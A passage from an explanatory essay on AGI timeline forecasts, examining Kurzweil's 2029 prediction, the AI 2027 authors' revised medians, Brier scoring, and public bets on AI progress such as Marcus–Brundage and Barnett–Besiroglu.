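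But all 15 predictions failed because human-level AI didn't exist by 2012, so they were not 15 separate trials. If another 15 people had made the same predictions, the formula would give 1/32, or 3%, although nothing about AI would have changed. The first correct prediction about AGI will also come after a series of wrong ones.

Kurzweil's score of 24% on his predictions for 2019 doesn't give the odds of general intelligence by 2029, because it averages predictions about poverty, phone calls and encryption. The early and late errors don't cancel out, because the people who predicted too early were mostly volunteering dates for general intelligence, while those who predicted too late were mostly answering questions about particular games and tests.

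The errors justify a wider range of dates than most of these forecasters gave, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended. Widening the range should make AGI by 2029 seem more likely to someone whose estimates cluster tightly around 2050, but less likely to Kurzweil, who says it will "definitely" arrive by then.

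## Is a single year a forecast or a guess?

A predicted year is a forecast if other people can argue with it beforehand and judge it afterwards. To allow this, it needs a defined event, a probability, reasoning that shows what would change the date, and some shorter-term predictions that could prove wrong first. A year with none of these is a guess, even if it turns out right. Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 is somewhere in between.

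The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more complete forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, specific enough that someone who disagrees can say exactly where. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks it would come earlier if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and later if a shortage of computing power around 2028 slows progress more than he expects. He separately gives an even chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do those jobs to actually doing half of them.

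### Testing Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil's wager with Kapor defines the predicted event fairly well, but his prediction of AGI is much vaguer. His email to Marcus doesn't specify how reliable the machine has to be, and a commenter on Marcus's post about the email noticed that the definition never requires the machine to perform its tasks correctly. Judges could therefore disagree about whether a system that gets each task right nine times in ten meets the definition.

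Kurzweil gives no probability either, only the word "definitely". He does derive the date from quantities that other people can check, mainly the price of computing. But by his own 2024 figures, computing became cheaper more slowly than his formula implied, yet he did not change the date.

The AI Futures Project instead makes its forecasts by extrapolating the length of software task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take. One of its milestones is an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of how long this task length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). He also lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years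 of human work to one. The second change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the new rate. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A derivation like this still contains guesses, but critics can at least see which number to dispute. Kokotajlo lowered the required task length because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

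Another commenter on Marcus's post complained that Kurzweil names no signs to look for before 2029, so nobody can show that he is wrong until then. The commenter called this a "messianic" prediction and asked what Kurzweil expected to see in, say, 2026. The complaint is unfair to his books, which made detailed, checkable predictions for 2009 and 2019. Volunteers judged most of the 2019 predictions false. The complaint is fairer about his later email, in which he restated the 2029 date without adding anything to look for before it.

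A nearer prediction helps only if it is more likely to come true when AGI is close than when it isn't. Suppose an invented forecaster gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 60% chance. The sign she looks for is an AI system that, by the end of 2027, has kept a small firm's accounts for a year without supervision. If AGI is coming by 2029, she thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing this, and if it isn't, a 30% chance. If the sign doesn't appear, Bayes' rule gives her new probability of AGI by 2029 as

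(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12/0.40 = 30%.

If the sign appears, her probability rises to 0.48/0.60, or 80%. She gives the sign a 60% chance of appearing, so the weighted average of her two possible future estimates is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, which is the 60% she started with. She should expect her estimate to change, but she shouldn't expect it to rise or fall on average, because if she did, she should have changed it already.

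Companies also leave out the intermediate steps. Anthropic, which makes Claude, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision and earlier milestones. The author supplies a definition, considers what would have to happen by 2027 for the prediction to be likely, and puts the chance that it comes true at about 6%.

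### Scoring the forecast

A forecast that includes a probability can be graded by its *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast for AGI by the end of 2029 | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
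| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20% | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| "2029" | none | none |

Someone could score Kurzweil by treating "definitely" as 99%, which would give him a penalty of 0.0001 if he is right and 0.98 if he is wrong. But the scorer would have chosen that number for him, and choosing 90% instead would reduce the penalty for being wrong to 0.81.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *q*, her expected score is

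*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

She controls only the last term, which is zero when she states the probability she believes. If she believes 60%, her expected score is 0.24 when she says so and about 0.36 when she says 95% to sound decisive.

A single score doesn't reveal much about a forecaster, though. If AGI arrives by the end of 2029, the person who said 20% will get 0.64, but things with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The 90% forecast scores better on average than the 20% forecast only if the real chance is above 55%, and one outcome can't show what the real chance was. Judging forecasters by their scores requires many predictions from each, preferably about different things.

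### How people misread *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* gave medians, but many readers remembered only the year in the title. The launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, gives the answer "Sort of no" to whether the team really thinks events will move so fast. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, but the team kept 2027, still his single most likely year, partly because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a four in five chance that events would go more slowly.

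In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project listed several errors in the press. Some newspapers compared an old mode with a new median and implied that the team had been confident about 2027. Some also credited Kokotajlo with dates from the project's website, which at the time showed a forecast based on Lifland's estimates. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 ran its version of the *Guardian* story under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), though the article mentions that 2027 had been a "most likely" date and that other members of the team expected later ones.

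The newspapers were nevertheless right that the authors had moved their dates back. The clarification includes a history of both men's medians for AGI:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| August 2021 (Kokotajlo), 2021 (Lifland) | 2029 | 2060 |
| December 2022 (Kokotajlo), July 2022 (Lifland) | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
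| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland reconstructed the 2018 figure from a probability that Kokotajlo had entered on Metaculus. Between the scenario's publication and the clarification, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Two careful people can also disagree widely. Their medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025.

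The scenario was detailed enough to check its pace against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%, but they preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

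In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, newer data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90%. At 75%, counting from the story's publication in April 2025, the same events would happen between about August 2027 and the end of 2028, before allowing for slower growth.

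Forecast dates then moved sharply earlier. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If METR is right, a 4% forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.92.

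All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

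That is a large revision to make mainly because of one report. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Its methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and thinks many should have revised their dates months earlier, given what the companies were already reporting.

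The November change reflects poorly on the model, but it shows why publishing the model was useful. The team had put a probability on something that could be checked within months. When the evidence went against their forecast, they admitted the error and revised it. They still don't know which part of the model was wrong.

### Where forecasters stood in 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave two different forecasts for AGI during 2026, which Marcus (2026) compares in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. At Davos in January, Hassabis thought AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. At Stanford a few months later, he said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year", or 2029 to 2031. The two ranges overlap only at 2031.

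In January, Hassabis defined AGI as a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity to produce something like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. Marcus doesn't quote a definition from the Stanford talk, so Hassabis may have used a less demanding one there. Marcus shares the January definition and predicts that AGI won't arrive this decade.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who were starting a company to automate all work, and titled one section "AGI will take another 3 decades". By November 2026, Erdil's timeline was shorter. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Erdil's median for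 full automation is 2040. The two forecasts from Erdil are compatible, because a forecaster can take an early arrival seriously and still think a much later one more likely.

Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, went further that month. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's own prediction that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, but he gives no probability for it.

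The table's last column gives a chance by the end of 2029 only where the forecast implies one. Some entries are limits. For example, the chance of something happening by 2027 is a minimum for its chance by 2029, because adding years can't lower it.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Date or chance stated | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better than people | 25% by 2032 | At most 25% |
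| Metaculus, March 2026 | One system meets the site's AGI checklist, including the model car | Median September 2032 | 25% to 50%, from the August 2025 forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Not given |
| Kurzweil, April 2026 | AI can perform any cognitive task an educated human can | "Definitely" by 2029 | No number |
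| Hassabis, January 2026, in Marcus | AI has every human cognitive ability, and physical skill | 5 to 10 years | No number |
| Hassabis, later in 2026, in Marcus | AGI, with no definition quoted | 2030, give or take a year | No number |
| Marcus, 2026 | Hassabis's January definition | Not this decade | No number |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author | At least 35% to 65% |
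| Christiano, November 2026, in Patel | Superintelligence could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown | At least 1 in 3, without a slowdown |
| Erdil, November 2026, in Patel | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | At least about 20% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026, in Patel | The same as Erdil | Over 50% before 2029 | Over 50% |

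Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, also publishes AGI forecasts, but its best-known one predates most of the systems that have changed other people's minds. The researchers' survey predates most of them too, and its results depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the question was about AI automating all human jobs, the survey's forecast was an even chance by 2116.

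The highest numbers in the table date from November 2026, after METR's report, and come from people whose job is to think about fast AI progress. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute figures are older, so some of the disagreement may disappear when those crowds next update their forecasts. None of the stated probabilities is close to "definitely", although "over 50%" could in principle mean almost anything up to certainty.

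### For and against naming a year

A named year makes a claim easy to check. Lifland told AXRP that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but that working out a specific possibility in detail is still valuable, even if it is unlikely. Without dated details, the team couldn't have graded its scenario. Kapor also couldn't easily have bet against a prediction that machine intelligence would arrive "eventually".

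The drawback of naming a single year is that people remember the year and forget the uncertainty. If nothing dramatic happens in 2027, many readers will conclude that *AI 2027* was wrong, even though its launch post implied that an uneventful 2027 was more likely than not. Kurzweil is more exposed to this than most, and one of Marcus's readers has already marked 1 January 2030 in the calendar as "Gloat Date".

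A single year can help people plan by giving them a deadline, but planning around it alone is risky. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. A decision usually depends on whether the probability is above some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $10 million if AGI arrives before 2029. It is worth taking at any probability above 10%, so Erdil, at 20%, and Kokotajlo, at 50%, should both take it. If it cost $3 million, the threshold would be 30%, and only Kokotajlo should. Patel reports that the two men don't regard the gap between their figures as huge, and agree that either is high enough to require a serious plan.

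A forecaster can add a probability to a year and keep most of the benefit of naming one. "60% by the end of 2029" is as easy to remember as "2029", and nobody can reasonably treat it as a promise.

### Predicting tasks instead of AGI

Forecasters can also predict whether AI will manage specific tasks over a shorter period. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) named two tasks in each of five areas. It gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for the harder one. The author checked the list on 13 August with help from two AI models.

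| Area | Task at 80% | By August | Task at 20% | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt | Not done, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that resembles a festival entry | Not done |
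| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Match or beat specified, much better games | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

If the probabilities were well judged, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December, which is still possible. Counting only the tasks marked "done" or "probably done" as successes gives an average Brier score of 0.16, the score to expect from well-judged forecasts of 80% and 20%. If the party, the short film and the mathematics paper also count by the end of the year, the score improves to 0.10. Someone who said 50% to everything would get 0.25. Ten predictions are too few to distinguish a very good forecaster from a lucky one,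 especially when one new model could complete several tasks at once.

People can still disagree about whether AI has completed a specific task. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and the author thought this fulfilled the spirit of the prediction. Others objected that AI couldn't yet explain such results well enough to write the paper. One of the two AI models answered that the birthday party had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other answered that it probably hadn't happened. The author decided in hindsight that the two film tasks were too close in difficulty.

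The author judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, but didn't automatically raise the odds of an intelligence explosion to match. One reason was that the tasks had been chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. AI was nowhere near managing the wedding, which involves months of negotiation and changing guests and is closer to most people's jobs than an olympiad problem is.

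## Which other public bets have been made, and how did they end?

People who bet against fast AI progress have lost the main bets that have ended so far. Other bets are still running, and no one accepted the largest offers.

| Parties | Date | Proposition | Stakes | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu against Tomás B. | April 2022 | AI will reach at most one of seven milestones | $500 each | 1 January 2026 | Barnett conceded in March 2023, Besiroglu in December 2023 |
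| Barnett and Besiroglu against Nathan Helm-Burger | April 2022 | The same | $500 against $1,500 | 1 January 2030 | The same |
| Gary Marcus, Vivek Wadhwa and others, offer to Elon Musk | May and June 2022 | AI will not pass three of five tests | $500,000 | 2029 | Musk did not take it up |
| Marcus and Damion Hankejh, offer to Musk | April 2024 | No AI will be smarter than any one human | $10 million | End of 2025 | Musk did not take it up |
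| Marcus against Miles Brundage | December 2024 | AI will manage fewer than eight of ten tasks | $2,000 against $20,000 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Freddie deBoer, offer to Scott Alexander | February 2026 | The US economy will stay "normal" on 17 measures | $5,000 | 14 February 2029 | Alexander declined three years and proposed 2036 |

### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance at over 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to raise the alarm. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu called the estimate strongly overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it.

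They bet on seven milestones rather than on AGI itself. They thought an AI anywhere near AGI could easily reach all seven, and bet that no more than one would be reached by the deadline. The table gives the milestones, what Barnett thought of each after he changed his mind, and their current status.

| Milestone | Barnett in hindsight | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years | On average, yes; in every subject, unclear |
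| Train one model with over 10³⁰ calculations, or with $1 billion of computing at cloud prices | Computation was doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough | Unclear, since companies rarely publish their costs |
| Score above 90% on the MATH problems without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Yes |
| Solve over 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the benchmark's checks | Unclear |
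| Win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Possibly easier than Paul Christiano had suggested | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Load and unload a dishwasher with a robot, reliably and about as fast as a person | He still thought they were right | Apparently not |
| Drive a Tesla with under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime, so the bar was low | Apparently not |

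The two men wrote careful rules for settling the bet. The dishwashing robot, for example, had to make errors in fewer than 1% of tests, and a video that didn't report the robot's failures would not count. If they disagreed, they would email the researchers who built the robot. The Tesla figure had to include mistakes that a human driver had stepped in to prevent.

Tomás B. took the bet for 2026 at even odds. Helm-Burger took the bet for 2030, on which Barnett and Besiroglu had set odds of three to one in their own favour. Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed to be over 75% sure that AI would reach at least two milestones.

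### The argument about the odds

Several readers objected that these odds did not test the post that prompted the bet. The post put the chance at just over 30%, so anyone who agreed with it had no reason to take a bet that made sense only above 75%.

Barnett answered that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so a person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should give the milestones a much higher one. How much higher depends on what that person expects if the alarming prediction is wrong. Let *c* be the chance that it is right, and suppose that AI would then certainly reach two milestones. Let *m* be the chance that AI reaches them anyway if the prediction is wrong. The overall chance of two milestones is

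*c* + (1 − *c*)*m*.

With *c* at 30%, this exceeds 75% only if *m* is above 64%. A reader could easily agree with the post and still think two milestones were less likely than that in an otherwise uneventful decade. For the even-odds bet, *m* needs to be only 29%, which makes Barnett's answer more convincing. But the 2026 deadline fell early in the post's window of three to seven years, so believers would have used a smaller *c* for that bet. The critics were right that someone could hold the post's view and turn down both offers.

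Other critics thought the bets showed that Barnett and Besiroglu expected AGI soon. One argued that anyone giving even odds on expert-level exam results, Olympiad gold and capable household robots by 2026 already had a short timeline. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI changing the economy. He had picked mostly benchmarks because they were neutral between people who expect AI to transform the world gradually and those who expect it to happen almost overnight. Both groups would expect high scores beforehand, but the second might not expect any economic effects until the very end.

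Shortly after the bets were made, Barnett wrote that he would probably lose the 2030 one. At those odds, he could still expect to make money if his chance of winning was above 25%. If he put his chance at 40%, for instance, his side could expect to gain 0.4 × $1,500 − 0.6 × $500, or $300.

### How Barnett and Besiroglu lost

Within months, an AI system scored about 50% on MATH, the jump that also surprised the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest. Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, the probabilities at which he would break even. He also downloaded the MATH problems, apparently for the first time, and found that existing software could solve many of them. The earlier record of 6.9% had made the benchmark look hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

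By November 2022 he expected to lose. He conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu followed on 23 December. Neither had strictly lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects, and the Olympiad gold was still more than two years away. They would have lost anyway, because Tomás B. and Helm-Burger needed only two milestones to win, and AI passed the MATH and Olympiad thresholds before the first deadline.

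In his retrospective, Barnett called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. He was surprised that so few people had accepted it, since anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen the mistakes. One reader thought he was too hard on himself about MMLU, because ordinary people scored only about 35% and GPT-3 about 45%, so reaching 80% was a real achievement. This seems right, since a test tends to look easier after a machine has passed it. Barnett's complaint about MATH is stronger, because he could have learned how routine the problems were by reading them before he bet.

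Losing the bet changed Barnett's timeline less than some readers thought it should. One argued that he should now accept the original post's dates, 2025 to 2029. Barnett replied that it depended on what people meant by AGI. Over two years, his median for an AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for an AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047, though he thought the mid-2030s most likely. The median was later because regulation, war or other setbacks could delay the transformation for a long time, but he also saw a good chance of no major delay. The bet showed he was wrong about the software, but it did not test his views about how quickly the world would change afterwards.

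### Exams, pictures and Olympiad medals

By early 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had given ChatGPT a D on one of his exams and bet Barnett that no AI would consistently earn A's on them by 2029. GPT-4 got an A within months. The bet covered several exams, so one A could not settle it, but the result removed much of the reason for Caplan's confidence.

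Scott Alexander's bet on image generators shows that people can disagree about whether a bet has been won even when they can all see the result. In 2022 he bet a reader that by mid-2025 an AI would be able to draw scenes with several specified details, such as a particular animal holding a particular object. He declared victory after about three months. Readers objected that some details were wrong and that robots had replaced the people in the descriptions, and he withdrew the claim. In 2025 he claimed victory again, using a much better model. AI had improved as fast as he had hoped, but he had interpreted the conditions too generously the first time.

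Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave AI a higher probability of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 than Christiano did, so the gold-medal scores of July 2025 counted in his favour. The evidence would be stronger if one had said "yes" and the other "no". If two people give an event chances of 20% and 10% and it happens, an observer who trusted them equally should think the first view twice as likely as the second to be right. Yudkowsky had also expected faster and more sudden progress than Christiano, but AI could win an Olympiad medal early even if progress were otherwise gradual.

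### Two offers to Elon Musk

Marcus has twice tried to get Musk to put money on his predictions. In 2022 Musk wrote to Jack Dorsey, the co-founder of Twitter, that AGI would probably exist by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe what followed. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet, with tests that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had devised. To win, Musk would need AI to pass three of five:

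- Watch a film and explain the characters, their conflicts and their motives.
- Read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, without gluing together existing libraries.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

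Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur and writer, matched the stake, and other supporters raised it to $500,000. Kelly offered to host the bet on the Long Now Foundation's site beside the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, and an AI conference offered to hold a debate. Musk did not respond. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should take the bet if he believed what he had said, though they admitted that half a million dollars was very little money to him.

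Musk may have missed a good bet. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. If that question used the same five tests, and the bet was at even odds, Musk could have expected to gain about $460,000. The terms did not require AI to cook or pass any other physical test, because any three of the other four tests were enough to win. Marcus had required three out of five when all five looked distant, and by January 2025 that requirement was much easier to meet than he had probably intended.

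Marcus's second offer was much safer for him. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and added that the total "sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed that of all humans within five years. *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* challenged only the first claim; Marcus said he didn't really understand the second. Hankejh, an investor, had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk would probably have lost, but Marcus's open letter included no criteria for deciding the winner, and with $10 million at stake the two sides would have needed to agree on them.

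### Eight tasks out of ten

At the end of 2024, Marcus found an opponent in Brundage, who expected fast progress and had recently left his job as OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which sets out their bet, lists ten tasks, most of them adapted from Marcus's earlier offers. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

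| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries to the standard of the *New York Times* without obvious inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
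| The most capable people | Write Pulitzer-quality fiction and non-fiction; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The two men left out cooking and other physical tasks, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. A panel of judges, whom both men must approve, will decide the result and can take months to do so. The judges will consider what is technically possible with modest resources, which the men suggest might be $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each task, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. Developers can adapt a system to each task to some extent, but they can't use ten completely separate systems. Both men agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

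Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 90.9%. Marcus needs only a 9.1% chance of winning to break even, so both men warn readers not to take the odds as a sign that Marcus lacks confidence.

However, both have promised to donate their own stake whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000 but chooses the charity, so losing costs him less if he thinks well of Marcus's charity. Suppose he would have donated $20,000 anyway and considers Marcus's charity half as good as his own. Losing then wastes only $10,000 in his eyes, and his break-even probability falls to about 83%. If he considers it 90% as good, losing wastes $2,000 and the break-even probability is 50%. The stakes alone therefore do not prove that he was over 90% sure, although both men say the odds reflect his strong confidence.

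In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. If they were right, Brundage's expected loss was about $16,000, because he gave ten-to-one odds on a bet where fair odds would have paid him nearly five to one.

AI has improved a great deal since then, so that forecast is out of date. The bet is still hard for Brundage to win, because only six of the tasks are at the level of ordinary adults or experts. Even if AI manages all six, he needs at least two of the four hardest. A reader of the announcement pointed out that few people could write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that three of these tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Brundage could lose even if AI meets Kurzweil's definition, which requires only what an educated human can do.

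As of late 2026, the video game task looks promising. Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 using fewer actions than the median human on nearly every level, and AI can play *Pokémon* about as well as a ten-year-old. But commercial games are longer and more varied than either test, and the bet requires success on almost any of them. Understanding novels also seems within reach. When models were much weaker, the same Metaculus forecasters gave it a 99% chance of happening before 2030.

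For films, obituaries and legal briefs, the main question is how often a system makes things up. The cost limit helps Brundage here, because a developer with $1 million to spend on computing can have a system look up every case it cites and check every statement in an obituary against its sources. The judges decide whether the result is "engaging" or "persuasive".

The programming task could be the worst of the six for him. If a system makes an average of one mistake per 10,000 lines, and the mistakes occur independently, only 37% of its 10,000-line programs will be free of mistakes. To raise that to 90%, it would have to average about one mistake per 95,000 lines. Few professional programmers could meet that standard. The judges may overlook trivial bugs, but if they don't, the wording gives Marcus a good argument.

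Of the four hardest tasks, converting written proofs into computer-readable form is probably Brundage's best chance. After mathematicians discussed the wording, Marcus and Brundage narrowed the task to proofs that rely on results already in computer-readable libraries, or close to them. They suggest testing a system on 20 papers and requiring it to convert them all. A system that succeeds on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 90% chance of being able to do this kind of conversion before 2030, but the bet ends two years earlier.

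Brundage would then need one more. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is the obvious candidate for a Nobel-quality discovery, if it holds up and if people contributed little to it. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but "Nobel-caliber" describes a standard, so the judges could reasonably count a result of that importance. No AI-written book or screenplay is a comparably strong candidate for the two literary tasks. Those tasks are also harder to settle, since people disagree about which human books deserve a Pulitzer.

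Brundage's most plausible route to eight therefore requires all six easier tasks, the proofs and a discovery. If each of these had a 90% chance and they were independent, he would get all eight 43% of the time. For a 90.9% chance overall, each would need to be nearly 99% likely. His true odds are somewhat better, because a system that can do one task is more likely to be able to do the others, and success on a literary task could make up for a failure on another. He has a real chance of winning, but it is too low to justify ten-to-one odds.

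Marcus, who does not expect AGI this decade, seems to have no reason to want out.

### Betting on the economy

On 14 February 2026, deBoer, an essayist and former academic, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that AI would not seriously disrupt the economy within three years. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he complains that people who make extraordinary predictions no longer have to prove them. He compares the excitement about AI with scientists' overblown predictions for the Human Genome Project, and argues that it is safest to assume tomorrow will be mostly like today. He takes claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him what it does now.

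DeBoer chose economic measures because he thinks terms such as AGI and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition, which lets people change what they mean when a prediction fails. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling quotes him as calling economic terms "more-or-less objective and measurable". DeBoer argues that if AI is about to transform everything, the effects should show up in employment, wages, productivity or inequality.

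To win, he needs all 17 of his conditions to hold on 14 February 2029. They include:

| Measure | DeBoer loses if |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | It is above 18% |
| People aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | The share is below 68% |
| Jobs in any one official occupational category | They have fallen by 50% or more |
| GDP after inflation | It has fallen by over 30% or risen by over 35% |
| Labour productivity | It has grown by over 8% in one year or 20% in three |
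| S&P 500 share index | It has fallen by over 60% or risen by over 225% |
| Employment in professional and business services | It has fallen by over 35% |
| Software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers, taken together | Their employment has fallen by over 45% |
| Top 1%'s share of income | It is 35% or more |

Most of these limits are very wide. GDP would have to grow by more than 10.5% a year to exceed its upper limit, and share prices by about 48% a year. DeBoer could win even if the country were in serious trouble, with 15% unemployment and a third fewer jobs in professional services.

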